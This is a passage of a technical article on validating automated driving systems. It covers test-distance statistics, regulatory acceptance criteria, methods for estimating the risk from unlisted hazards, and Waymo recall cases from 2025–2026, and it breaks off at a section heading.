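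Strict tests also reject good systems. A system that brakes needlessly one-tenth as often as the limit allows still has a 26% chance of at least one such event in 18 million km. If one occurs, the system fails, and the team may not extend the test because that would give a bad system a second chance to pass by luck. Betschinske and colleagues say that the team must modify the system if the event was potentially severe enough, and then start a new test. Repeated attempts also increase the chance of passing by luck. If ten successive versions were all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one of them passed at 95% confidence would be 40%. This is a problem for learned functions because teams retrain them often.

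The benchmark is cautious in one respect, since most needless braking doesn't cause a collision. Engineers can account for this by dividing the acceptable collision rate by the probability that needless braking causes one. With the earlier invented figures, a car follows closely in 1 case in 10 and its driver fails to stop in 1 of 20 such cases, so 1 needless braking in 200 causes a collision. The acceptable rate of needless braking rises to one in 30,000 km, and the test distance at 95% confidence falls from 18 million km to 90,000 km. This reduction depends on an assumption about following drivers. If the correct figure for failing to stop is 1 in 8, as it was with low sun included, the test distance should have been 225,000 km.

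In another respect, the benchmark is too generous because it compares needless braking with all rear-end collisions, including those an emergency braking system cannot prevent.

The assumption of a constant average rate again depends on the mix of driving conditions. If needless braking happens mainly in low sun, its rate stays constant only as long as the share of driving in low sun does. Betschinske and colleagues therefore require an argument that the test routes sufficiently cover both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Whoever makes that argument can describe how varied the routes are, but has no list of unknown scenarios to check them against.

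### Attempts to shorten the test

These distances grow quickly as the harm becomes rarer. If the criterion concerned deaths, and people in the invented country drove 200 million km per fatal accident, a fleet would have to drive 600 million km without one. Betschinske and colleagues therefore compared ways to reduce road testing. They worked with the supplier Continental, which paid for the research and would presumably benefit from shorter tests, but they concluded that every approach has gaps or other serious weaknesses and that none can fully replace driving on real roads. They call their ratings of the individual approaches subjective, but their reasons are easy to follow.

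Engineers can test on routes where failures are more likely and then correct the result for that choice. To do this, they have to know how the chosen routes differ from ordinary driving in every respect that affects the system, and Betschinske and colleagues found no work that had worked this out for road tests. They make an exception for tests that leave out conditions in which the system is guaranteed to be inactive. If the snow check misses 5% of snowy hours, there is no such guarantee, and a team that never tests in snow leaves out the hours in which the function drives outside its envelope.

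Manufacturers can also replay recorded drives through new software instead of repeating the road test after each change, as long as the sensors stay the same and the team has shown that the replay gives valid results. However, replaying 300 hours of driving outside the envelope a hundred times still provides evidence from only those 300 hours.

Redundancy can reduce the testing needed for each part. If a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one object in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object once in a million. Engineers could then confirm each channel's miss rate with a few thousand objects. But if both channels miss the same objects in dense fog, the pair misses one object in 1,000, no better than one channel alone. Independence measured inside the design envelope is therefore weak evidence that the channels would fail independently outside it.

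A Bayesian analysis begins with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. With the widely used Jeffreys' prior, the shortest passing distance at 95% falls from about 3.0 to 1.9 times *B*. It falls because this prior gives more weight to rates near zero before the car has driven at all. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify a shorter test. Results from an earlier vehicle could justify a more favourable prior, but even a small change to a system can greatly alter its behaviour, and no standard method accounts for this.

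Scenario tests, in simulation or on a track, have the most support among researchers. A team estimates how often each scenario occurs per hour, measures how often the system fails in it, multiplies the two, and adds up the results for all scenarios. This can work well for estimating the risk from conditions inside the design envelope. Betschinske and colleagues found no accepted threshold for when a set of scenarios covers enough real driving conditions, and they think it is probably impossible to describe every real-world influence. Checking coverage also requires data from real driving, so scenario testing will probably still depend partly on road tests even if the other problems are solved.

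### Acceptance criteria in standards and law

How strict a validation target is depends on the acceptance criterion it is derived from. ISO 21448 names several principles for choosing that criterion, and a car that passes under one could fail under another. A manufacturer can require that a new system be at least as safe as a comparable existing one, that it prevent more harm than it causes (a positive risk balance), or that its risk be as low as reasonably practicable.

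Putze and colleagues point out that none of the standard's clauses on hazards, triggers and test planning requires a number. In civil aviation, by contrast, catastrophic failure conditions must occur less than once per billion hours. If that limit applied to a car, the zero-failure bound would require three billion hours without a failure, 10,000 times as many as in the illustrative test.

The standard still has legal weight. UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in it, and German law treats compliance with it as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) describes how the same UN regulation uses a model of a competent and careful human driver to consider which accidents are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A careful driver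 would probably stop for a person behind a large mirror, even if they had never imagined that situation. Matching such a driver can therefore be hardest in conditions for which designers have no evidence.

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a broader regulation, which has yet to take effect. It sets uniform provisions for approving automated driving systems in cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists it as number 185.

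The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems for fully automated vehicles. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. The manufacturer must supply its acceptance criteria and show that the system meets them.

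This definition concerns the overall level of risk, so a car may do worse than a human in front of a mirror if it does sufficiently better elsewhere. It compares risks only within the ODD, so it includes unpredicted conditions that the ODD's wording happens to admit, but not driving in snow if the ODD excludes snow. The regulation separately requires the manufacturer to explain how the design keeps operation safe in conditions that would exceed the ODD.

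The regulation also requires manufacturers to select critical scenarios, which it defines as including unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability. Once a manufacturer selects a condition, that condition is predicted, so these tests add to the part of the process that covers known conditions.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated valet parking. Until then, the EU had allowed at most 1,500 registrations a year of each fully automated vehicle type, and the European Commission is starting to lift that limit with parking. Total residual risk is comparatively low in parking because the maximum speed of 30 km/h limits the severity of harm and a car park contains less variety than a city.

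The system must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests and can demand further scenarios within the ODD. Because the designers don't choose these scenarios, they may include a condition that the ODD allows but the designers never listed.

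## How can the risk from conditions nobody listed be estimated?

A validation target limits the total risk but doesn't show how much of it comes from conditions nobody has listed, such as a person with a mirror. A team that logs the unlisted conditions it encounters can estimate how often new kinds will appear, without knowing what they will be.

### Counting the kinds seen once

Suppose a test fleet logs 2,000 anomalies, meaning events in which the detector made a serious error or the safety driver had to take over. Engineers sort them into kinds, such as "reflection in a shop window" or "person in a costume". Some kinds occur dozens of times, but 120 occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which dates from 1953, gives the chance that the next anomaly will be of a kind not yet in the log:

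kinds seen once / all observations = 120 / 2,000 = 6%.

This works because an anomaly picked at random from the log can be treated as the latest to arrive. It is new compared with the other 1,999 exactly when it is the only one of its kind, which is true of 120 of the 2,000. The algebra gives the same result. If kind *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of all anomalies, the expected number of kinds that occur exactly once in *n* observations is Σ *n* *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by *n* gives Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, the expected total share of the kinds that *n* − 1 observations would miss.

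The 6% is a share of anomalies, not of driving. If the fleet drove a million kilometres to collect its log, a new kind of anomaly turns up about once every 8,300 km.

The estimate assumes that the anomalies, including the next one, are independent draws from one fixed mix. A carnival can put 40 costumes into the log in one afternoon, which adds many observations but little information about other days. If the fleet moves to another city, the 6% no longer applies. The estimate also leaves out errors that the team has no way of noticing. If the detector misses the person with the mirror, but the car was going to turn off before reaching them anyway, probably nobody notices and the anomaly never reaches the log.

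### What counts as a new kind?

The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort anomalies into kinds. Suppose 60 of the 120 anomalies seen once form 30 natural pairs, such as a pedestrian carrying a mirror and a pedestrian carrying a pane of glass. If the engineers merge each pair into one kind seen twice, only 60 kinds seen once remain, and the estimate drops from 6% to 3% even though nothing on the road has changed.

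Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show how strong this effect can be by counting how much data from body-worn motion sensors fell into states with too few examples. Sorting one set of 1,533 recordings by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With still finer sorting, about 95% of the data lay in states with fewer than five examples. They got about the same figure from 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and they take this as a sign that the method is general. The similar figures may only show that fine sorting of a small dataset leaves few examples in each state.

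A definition tied to repairs is less arbitrary. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that a failure should count as new if the measures taken against earlier failures would not have dealt with it. By this rule, the failure with the pane of glass is new if the detector still misses the person carrying the glass after engineers have retrained the detector on mirrors. The engineers have to test this, but the answer doesn't depend on the words they use to describe the failure.

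The Good–Turing estimate doesn't measure severity. The next new kind of anomaly may be a plastic bag that makes the car slow briefly, or a child whom the detector misses. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each state by its consequences, but nobody can assign a weight to a state that nobody has imagined. A team can apply the estimate to serious anomalies alone, though the result still won't show how severe they can be. If 30 of the 120 anomalies seen only once were serious, the chance that the next anomaly is both new and serious is about 30/2,000, or 1.5%.

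### When can a team stop looking?

A team that recalculates the estimate every week and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough will sometimes stop because of a lucky week. Li and colleagues worked out an upper limit that stays valid however often a team checks it. They developed it for testing AI systems such as chatbots and agents before release, but note that it could also be used in other fields, for instance to estimate how common unobserved animal species are.

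The method uses an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the chance of a new failure is below some value *u*. In a simple version where the gambler stakes everything each time, each trial without a new failure multiplies the money by 1 + *u*, and each trial with one multiplies it by *u*. With *u* at 10%, 32 trials in a row without a new failure turn 1 unit into more than 20. If the true chance were 10% or more throughout, the gambler could expect no profit, and the probability of ever reaching 20 units would be at most 5%. After such a run, the team can therefore reject, with 95% confidence, the possibility that the chance was 10% or more throughout. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, because early trials tend to contain many new failures.

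Li and colleagues tried it on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 categories. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. They also tried having a language model identify the failed sessions, with people checking only some of its results. This cut human checks to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. Using the model this way works only if every real failure has some chance of being checked by a person. Otherwise the model could miss the same kind of failure every time, as annotators can miss people behind glass doors.

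The method can also handle a difference between test conditions and later use, but only if the team knows how much more often each task will occur in use than in testing. For example, it could account for a known rise in the share of dusk driving, but not for the arrival of an unknown vehicle type.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many recorded scenarios a dataset needs to contain every category above a chosen frequency. For a single category that makes up 0.1% of scenarios, about 3,000 independent scenarios give 95% confidence that the dataset contains it. But if a thousand rarer categories each make up 0.01% of scenarios, together they account for 10%, and a dataset of 3,000 would miss about three quarters of those categories.

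### The heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has long worked on automated vehicle safety, argues that this kind of accumulation could make road testing ineffective. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he compares two hypothetical worlds where a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise equally often, once per million miles. The table makes the same comparison in kilometres and with smaller numbers. In each world, a fleet drives 10 million km and its engineers repair every hazard they find.

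| | Few frequent hazards | Many rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hazards | 10 | 100,000 |
| Rate of each hazard | 1 per million km | 1 per 10 billion km |
| Rate of all hazards together | 1 per 100,000 km | 1 per 100,000 km |
| Hazards found in 10 million km | Practically all | About 100 |
| Share of hazards remaining | 0.005% | 99.9% |
| Rate after repairs | 1 per 2.2 billion km | 1 per 100,100 km |

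A hazard with rate *r* stays undiscovered over a distance *t* with probability e^(−*rt*). That probability is 0.005% for a frequent hazard with *rt* = 10 and 99.9% for a rare one with *rt* = 0.001. In the world with many rare hazards, the fleet would have to drive about 7 billion km to find half of them.

Before any repairs, the total event rate is the same whether there are a few frequent hazards or many rare ones, so a validation target cannot distinguish the two cases, but the Good–Turing estimate can. Suppose the engineers log about 100 events in each case before repairing anything. With a few frequent hazards, each kind occurs about ten times, hardly any occurs only once, and the estimate is close to zero. With many rare hazards, nearly every event is the only one of its kind, and the estimate is close to 100%. A team that keeps logging new kinds of events therefore has reason to doubt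 that more finding and fixing will help much.

Koopman leaves open which world is closer to real traffic. He puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the subject, and in his post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) he says only that a heavy tail could make a cycle of driving, failing and fixing insufficient. Real roads presumably have both kinds of hazard, so early repairs would bring large gains and later ones smaller gains.

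The argument also assumes that each hazard needs its own repair. If training on one mirror also teaches the detector to find people behind panes of glass and polished tabletops, one discovery removes many rare hazards. Koopman's post allows for this, since it recommends generalising from recorded events to whole classes of unusual situations. But a repair can achieve less than the table assumes. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, describe the "pesticide paradox" from software testing. A program corrected until it passes a set of tests is free only of the faults those tests can find, and may still fail in a slightly different situation.

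In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman writes that companies cannot catch every unusual case and need only catch enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. He thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Meanwhile, he argues, robotaxi companies depend on remote staff who help a car when it is uncertain. This can reduce the harm from conditions nobody listed, but only if the car detects that it needs help. If its detector misses the person with the mirror and reports an empty road with no uncertainty, the car will not request help.

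### Starting from the least favourable assumption

The prior in a Bayesian analysis can shorten the required test considerably, as Jeffreys' prior does, so critics can fairly ask where it came from. Strigini, Bishop, Povyakalo, Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to meet this objection. Assessors state only the one or two beliefs they can defend, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion.

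Suppose a function's harmful failure rate must be at most *p*, one per million km. From the way the team designed and analysed the function, assessors are 90% confident that the rate is in fact at most ε, one per 100 million km. They commit themselves to nothing else. The least favourable prior then puts 90% of the probability exactly at ε, the good rate that a clean test supports least. It puts the other 10% just above *p*, because a clean test is worst at ruling out rates that barely miss the limit. After *t* kilometres without a harmful failure, the confidence that the rate is at most *p* is at least

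0.9 e^(−ε*t*) / [0.9 e^(−ε*t*) + 0.1 e^(−*pt*)].

This reaches 95% after about 755,000 km. The zero-failure bound, which uses no prior belief, requires 3 million km.

The saving depends on the assessors' 90% prior confidence. If they can defend only 50%, the same 755,000 km give 68% confidence, and reaching 95% takes 2.97 million km, almost as far as with no prior belief. The belief also has to be about the total failure rate, including failures in unlisted conditions, such as in front of mirrors. Design analysis is mostly evidence about conditions that designers thought of, so it seems unlikely to justify 90% confidence in a total that includes conditions they missed. Still, assessors using this method have to write down how confident they are, so someone who has seen the surprise log can challenge the number.

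Conditions can also change after the test. In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Koopman points out that every software update and every change in the environment can invalidate earlier experience. Conservative Bayesian inference accounts for this by adding another explicit belief, the probability that the function is at least as safe in the new situation as in the old one. In a simple version, assessors are 95% confident after the test that the old rate met the limit and 90% confident that the new rate is no higher than the old. The new rate can exceed the limit only if at least one of these beliefs is false. The probability of that is at most 5% + 10%, so the assessors can be at least 85% confident that the new rate meets the limit.

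If the assessors have no idea whether the new city is more dangerous for the detector, they cannot state the second belief, and the old test contributes very little. The method therefore shows how much the conclusion depends on the claim that evidence carries over to a new environment, but it doesn't make that claim true.

### Finding new triggering conditions

None of these estimates identifies the unlisted conditions. Engineers can look for them by finding errors that the listed conditions don't explain. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) do this in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, using the lidar network that three of them had built earlier to predict missed objects from factors such as weather, reflections and occlusion.

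The engineers first fill in the network's probability tables from 80% of the recordings. For each object in the remaining 20%, they look up the probability the network assigned to what happened, such as the lidar system missing a fully visible car in dry weather. They then calculate what share of the training objects had an outcome at least as improbable. If that share is below 5%, the object counts as surprising, and if more than 5% of the objects in a scene are surprising, they pass the scene to experts. The experts either name a possible triggering condition or attribute the scene to chance. Finally, the engineers add the new condition to the network, fill in the tables again and check whether fewer scenes are surprising than before.

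On average, the test selected 3.7% of the scenes, few enough for the experts to study each one. In one run on missed objects, they examined 62 scenes and found a possible new condition in 33. Their list included dense traffic, unusual vehicle dimensions, construction work and cars loaded on a trailer. It also included labeling mistakes, which are a problem with the test rather than the lidar system.

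| Change to the network | Change in surprising scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density influences misses | −25% | Accepted |
| Traffic density influences occlusion | −50% | Accepted |
| Motorway or city influences misses | −4% | Inconclusive |
| Parked, stopped or moving influences misses | +29% | Rejected |

The result for motorway or city driving was inconclusive because less than half a per cent of the data came from cities. Designers might not list cars on a trailer, but the researchers could not test this condition because the recordings had no labels for it.

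The method could find the mirror if a test car had recorded one and an annotator had marked the person behind it. Missing that person would be surprising on a dry street in daylight, and an expert would probably see the reason at once. If the annotator had also overlooked the person, the data would contain no miss to explain. Adee and colleagues also warn that they cannot show that a finished network is complete, and that traffic density may only be a proxy for another factor.

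Good–Turing can be tried on the experts' list. They mentioned ten conditions 90 times in total, and only one of these, a divider on the road, came up just once. The estimated chance that the next mention would be of a new condition is therefore 1/90, or about 1%. This is almost certainly too low for driving in general, because the mentions come from 33 scenes recorded mainly on motorways, several often belong to the same scene, and the experts used broad terms such as "context".

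### Data from cars in service

Test fleets are small compared with the number of cars customers drive. Reichenbächer and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen are developing a way to use data from production cars. Software would describe each drive as a series of simple actions, such as "changes to the right lane" or "decelerates", and fit a short formula to each movement. These descriptions are much smaller than video, so a car could transmit them, and engineers could work out how often each scenario occurs in ordinary traffic.

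This should help with the known part of the residual risk, where designers need to know how often a car cuts in or a leading vehicle brakes hard. It is less suited to finding something unlisted, such as a mirror, because the descriptions include only what the car's own sensors and software recognised. They omit any person the detector missed, and their vocabulary has no action for carrying furniture. To find such cases, engineers need the original recordings of moments when something seemed to go wrong.

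According to Reichenbächer and colleagues' summary of ISO 21448, before releasing a system a manufacturer must define a process for monitoring vehicles in the field. The manufacturer may have to reconsider its risk evaluation if a new hazard, insufficiency or triggering condition is found, or if an assumption about the environment or traffic rules no longer holds. At higher levels of automation, monitoring may require a data recorder in the car, which can capture scenarios in which an emergency system reacted, a driver took over unexpectedly or the car entered a minimal risk condition. These are sensible moments to record, but they all require the car or the driver to have noticed something.

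In 2021, the US road safety agency NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Such reports can reveal a condition that the car did not detect and nobody in it noticed beforehand, but only after the harm has occurred.

### Learning from the field or coping on board?

Gansch and Adee argue that field observation deals with ontological uncertainty, which is ignorance of something the model leaves out, better than on-board tolerance does. They use "tolerance" for measures such as sensors with overlapping views and networks that output their own uncertainty. They reason that designers can build only limited knowledge into a car, whereas observation can add to what the designers know. But they also write that some tolerance is necessary to cope with unforeseen scenarios, because prevention and observation will not reduce the uncertainty enough.

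The two claims are compatible because the measures protect different people. A report about the mirror lets engineers repair the detector, which can help everyone who later carries a mirror across a road, but the first person to do so is protected only by the measures already on board the vehicle.

How much field observation can achieve depends on the size of the fleet. In the invented world with 100,000 hazards, each occurring once per 10 billion km, a thousand robotaxis that each drive 100,000 km a year would cover 100 million km and encounter about 1% of the hazards. A million private cars that each drive 15,000 km a year would cover 15 billion km and encounter about 78%. If somebody recognised and repaired each hazard at its first appearance, one year of driving by the larger fleet would remove most of the risk. But about 78,000 times during that year, a car would encounter a hazard its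 designers had not prepared for. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of these encounters end in harm, so slow speeds and a second sensor matter even if nobody can calculate their benefit in advance.

### Can ignorance have a number?

Some researchers doubt that anyone should quantify this kind of ignorance. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd use the economist Sheila Dow's hierarchy of uncertainty, which the log of 2,000 anomalies can illustrate.

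| Level | What is uncertain | In the surprise log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome of a known random process | Whether the next anomaly is new, if the chance is 6% |
| 2 | The probability itself | Whether the chance is 6% or, say, 7% |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete | Whether the log contains all relevant anomalies |
| 4 | The structure that produces the outcomes | Whether anomalies come from a stable mix of kinds at all |

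At levels 1 and 2, a team can calculate variances and confidence intervals. At level 3, it has to judge how complete its evidence is. Burton and Herd say that reliable quantitative statements are no longer possible at level 4, where people can at most rank their assumptions by how much they trust them. They use "unknown unknowns" to mean complete ignorance at this level. They argue that it cannot be managed from within the system's perspective, and that resolving it takes someone outside with other knowledge of the system and its surroundings.

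On this view, the figure of 6% is a precise answer to the wrong question, one at level 2, and is based on assumed answers at levels 3 and 4. A precise number can also distract readers from what it omits. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) make a related complaint that the terms in industry standards emphasise reducing the risk from specifically identified hazards, although a driverless car operates in an open world.

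The objection is correct about what the number means, but that doesn't make the number useless. Some limits require neither a list of the kinds of hazard nor an assumption about how many exist. If a fleet drives 3 million km without a harmful failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is one per million km. This limit covers every mirror and ferry deck the cars met, whether or not anyone recognised them. It still depends on later driving resembling the test, which is a belief at level 4.

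Many decisions also need only a rough estimate. The fleet with 120 single anomalies found a new kind about every 8,300 km. If it has 100 cars that each drive 200 km a day, its engineers have to deal with two or three new kinds daily. Expanding to 1,000 cars in the same city would at first raise that to about 24 a day. If the engineers can investigate and repair only five a day, they should not expand yet, even if the estimate is three times too high.

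A low number deserves less trust, because a team can get one by sorting events into broad categories, driving only on familiar streets or failing to notice errors. Burton and Herd want quantitative evidence together with qualitative argument, and a safety case that leaves only mild uncertainty at all four levels. For a surprise log, this means checking the assumptions behind the 6% separately, for instance by having people who did not build the detector search the recordings for anomalies that were never logged.

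## Which kinds of conditions have led to failures in service?

Recalls and investigations show some of the conditions that have caused problems on public roads. It helps to sort the cases by whether the designers had listed the condition, whether the ODD allowed it, whether the vehicle perceived it, and which response failed. Companies do not usually publish their hazard lists, so some of these classifications are inferences. For example, if a car's software has a special response to floodwater, someone must have listed floodwater. If a driverless car was on an ordinary trip, the ODD presumably allowed the conditions, although a faulty check could also have let the car leave its ODD.

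Most of the cases here involve the robotaxi company Waymo. It operates on a much larger scale than its US rivals, so the number of its cases is a poor guide to how its safety compares with theirs.

### Floodwater that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filled in for the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. The flood swept it into a creek, but nobody was hurt.

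Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, which was every vehicle with its fifth- or sixth-generation system that could drive without a person at the wheel. It described the defect as slowing without stopping for water on higher-speed roads. It left the cause field blank, so it is unclear whether the software underestimated the danger or followed a rule only to slow down.

Floodwater was clearly a predicted condition. The software could detect it and had a response to it, and Waymo already treated flash floods as a reason to stop driving. It had paused its San Francisco service over a flash-flood warning in December 2025, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Another Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater in San Antonio earlier that April, according to KEDT's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Two flash-flood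 warnings were in force there on 20 April, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. The public documents do not show whether Waymo had gathered evidence about how the car responds on flooded high-speed roads, so it is unclear whether the condition was covered as well as predicted.

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed its approved scope of operation, using weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might encounter a flooded high-speed road. The earlier scope must therefore have included some of those conditions.

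Waymo called these changes an interim remedy, and NHTSA asked it for an amended report describing the final one. By September, Waymo had updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's route, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). No public recall document appears to identify that update as the final remedy. SFist (2026) reported that regulators had opened an investigation before the recall, but the chronology in Waymo's recall report does not mention one. NHTSA does not seem to have published any findings on the cause.

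The interim remedy did not keep cars out of floodwater. All affected vehicles had it from 20 April, but a month later an empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) also describes a journalist's ride there in which the car drove through flooded roads several times before leaving her stranded. In Austin in early May, a Waymo car seems to have made the opposite error. Witnesses cited by Traffic Technology Today said it stalled because of water that human drivers in the next lane crossed without difficulty.

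A camera image shows the surface of a large puddle but not its depth, so it is hard for a car to avoid driving into deep water without also stopping for shallow puddles and blocking traffic.

### Cars that stopped in the way

On 18 November 2026, downtown San Francisco had its heaviest rain for that date since 1918. Waymo had reduced the number of cars on the road beforehand and suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. By then, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026), one car had stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the only passable lanes. The mayor counted at least five stuck cars. *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (Infobae, 2026) reported that a passenger said remote staff needed half an hour to move her car into the right-hand lane.

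The car on Oak Street seems to have detected the water, since it stopped before reaching it. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes another car as disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard, and that car may have driven into the water before it stopped. The public accounts do not cover why each car stopped or whether Waymo's weather limits still allowed cars on those streets.

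Stopping had also caused trouble in December 2025, when a power cut hit 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. KTVU describes videos in which some Waymo cars turned on their hazard lights and stopped at junctions without crossing, while others stopped in the middle. In *Days After Mass Bricking Event, Waymo Fleet Shuts Down Again*, Landymore mentions a video of at least five cars stuck at one junction. Traffic lights fail in every city, so the designers had almost certainly listed dark lights among the conditions they expected. The hazard lights suggest that the cars detected a problem, but the cars then failed to cross the junction or at least get out of the way.

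### Closed freeway lanes

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

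Waymo said the Bay Area events may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The repair depends on the cause. If the car doesn't recognise a line of cones as a closure, training on more images of closures may help. If it recognises the closure but treats, say, a truck drifting towards its lane as the greater danger, engineers have to change how it ranks hazards.

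Waymo's update addressed both problems and also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. All its driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June, and public freeway rides resumed from 30 July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways. The department noted that these incidents had happened after Waymo's corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped its driverless freeway service in every state.

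*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that Waymo filed another recall for closed freeway lanes on 19 November and was still developing the remedy. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (AutoSpies, 2026) counts 11 closed-lane incidents in the filing, all between 1 October and 9 November. The June update therefore didn't solve the problem, but it may have made such errors rarer. Checking this would require knowing how far the cars drove on freeways before and after the update.

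### Buses, officers and towed vehicles

In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because they could pass stopped school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped for a bus with flashing lights but moved off before the lights went out or the stop arm folded back. Waymo's description of the defect mentions features that keep its cars from impeding "priority vehicles", which suggests that a rule for making way for those vehicles interfered with the rule for waiting for school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall update had failed. The Straits Times reported that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

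Another recall followed a collision in May 2026 at a junction where police officers were directing traffic. A Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal to stop. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Waymo completed an update for this problem on 6 November.

Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) describes a 2024 recall prompted by the risk that Waymo's software might inaccurately predict the movement of a towed vehicle. The designers had probably anticipated tow trucks, but they may not have anticipated every way of attaching a vehicle to one.

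The table also includes a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board opened investigations. A question mark means that the answer is unclear from public documents.

| Case | Listed | ODD admitted it | Perceived | Response that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded fast road, San Antonio | Yes | Yes, until that day | Yes | Stopping before the water |
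| Flooded streets, San Francisco | Yes | ? | On Oak Street, apparently; elsewhere ? | Staying out of the way |
| Dark traffic lights | Almost certainly | Apparently | Apparently | Crossing or clearing the junction |
| Ramp closures, Phoenix | Almost certainly | Apparently | No | Recognising the signs |
| Closed lanes, Bay Area, May 2026 | Almost certainly | Apparently | ? | Recognising the closure, ranking hazards, or both |
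| Stopped school bus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Waiting long enough |
| Officer directing traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes, then hidden | Keeping to the instruction |
| Vehicle under tow | ? | Apparently | Apparently | Predicting its movement |
| Child near a school | Almost certainly | Yes | ? | ? |

Nearly all of these conditions were predicted, and in at least three cases the car detected the condition but still responded wrongly. A better detector alone would not have prevented those failures.

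However, the table can't be used to estimate how much risk comes from unpredicted conditions. Regulators tend to act when the same kind of failure recurs, so a single accident involving a mirror is less likely to lead to a recall. Recall reports also describe defects in broad terms, such as "construction zone". Any designer would list construction zones, but may not have predicted the unusual arrangement of cones that the software handled wrongly.

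### Combinations of familiar conditions

Cars may fail when two conditions that they handle well separately occur together. The collision at the hand-directed junction fits this pattern best. The car obeyed the officer, and cars routinely handle passing traffic, but it stopped following the instruction once traffic hid the officer.

By Waymo's description, the San Antonio recall also fits, because the defect concerned flooded lanes only on higher-speed roads. This implies that the cars responded adequately on slower roads. The stranded car in Atlanta casts some doubt on this, unless it was also on a fast road. The Bay Area construction zones fit only if the software recognised the closures but gave priority to another hazard.

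The Phoenix failures do not seem to have required a combination of conditions. The cars drove past ramp closure signs that they did not recognise, and such signs are an ordinary part of driving. One can always find a second circumstance, such as darkness or heavy traffic, so calling the failures a combination is informative only if tests show that the cars handle the signs well without that circumstance.

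Designers can't test every combination, so they need a way to choose which to test. Conflicts between rules, such as making way for one vehicle and waiting for another, seem a sensible place to start.

### One weakness in every car

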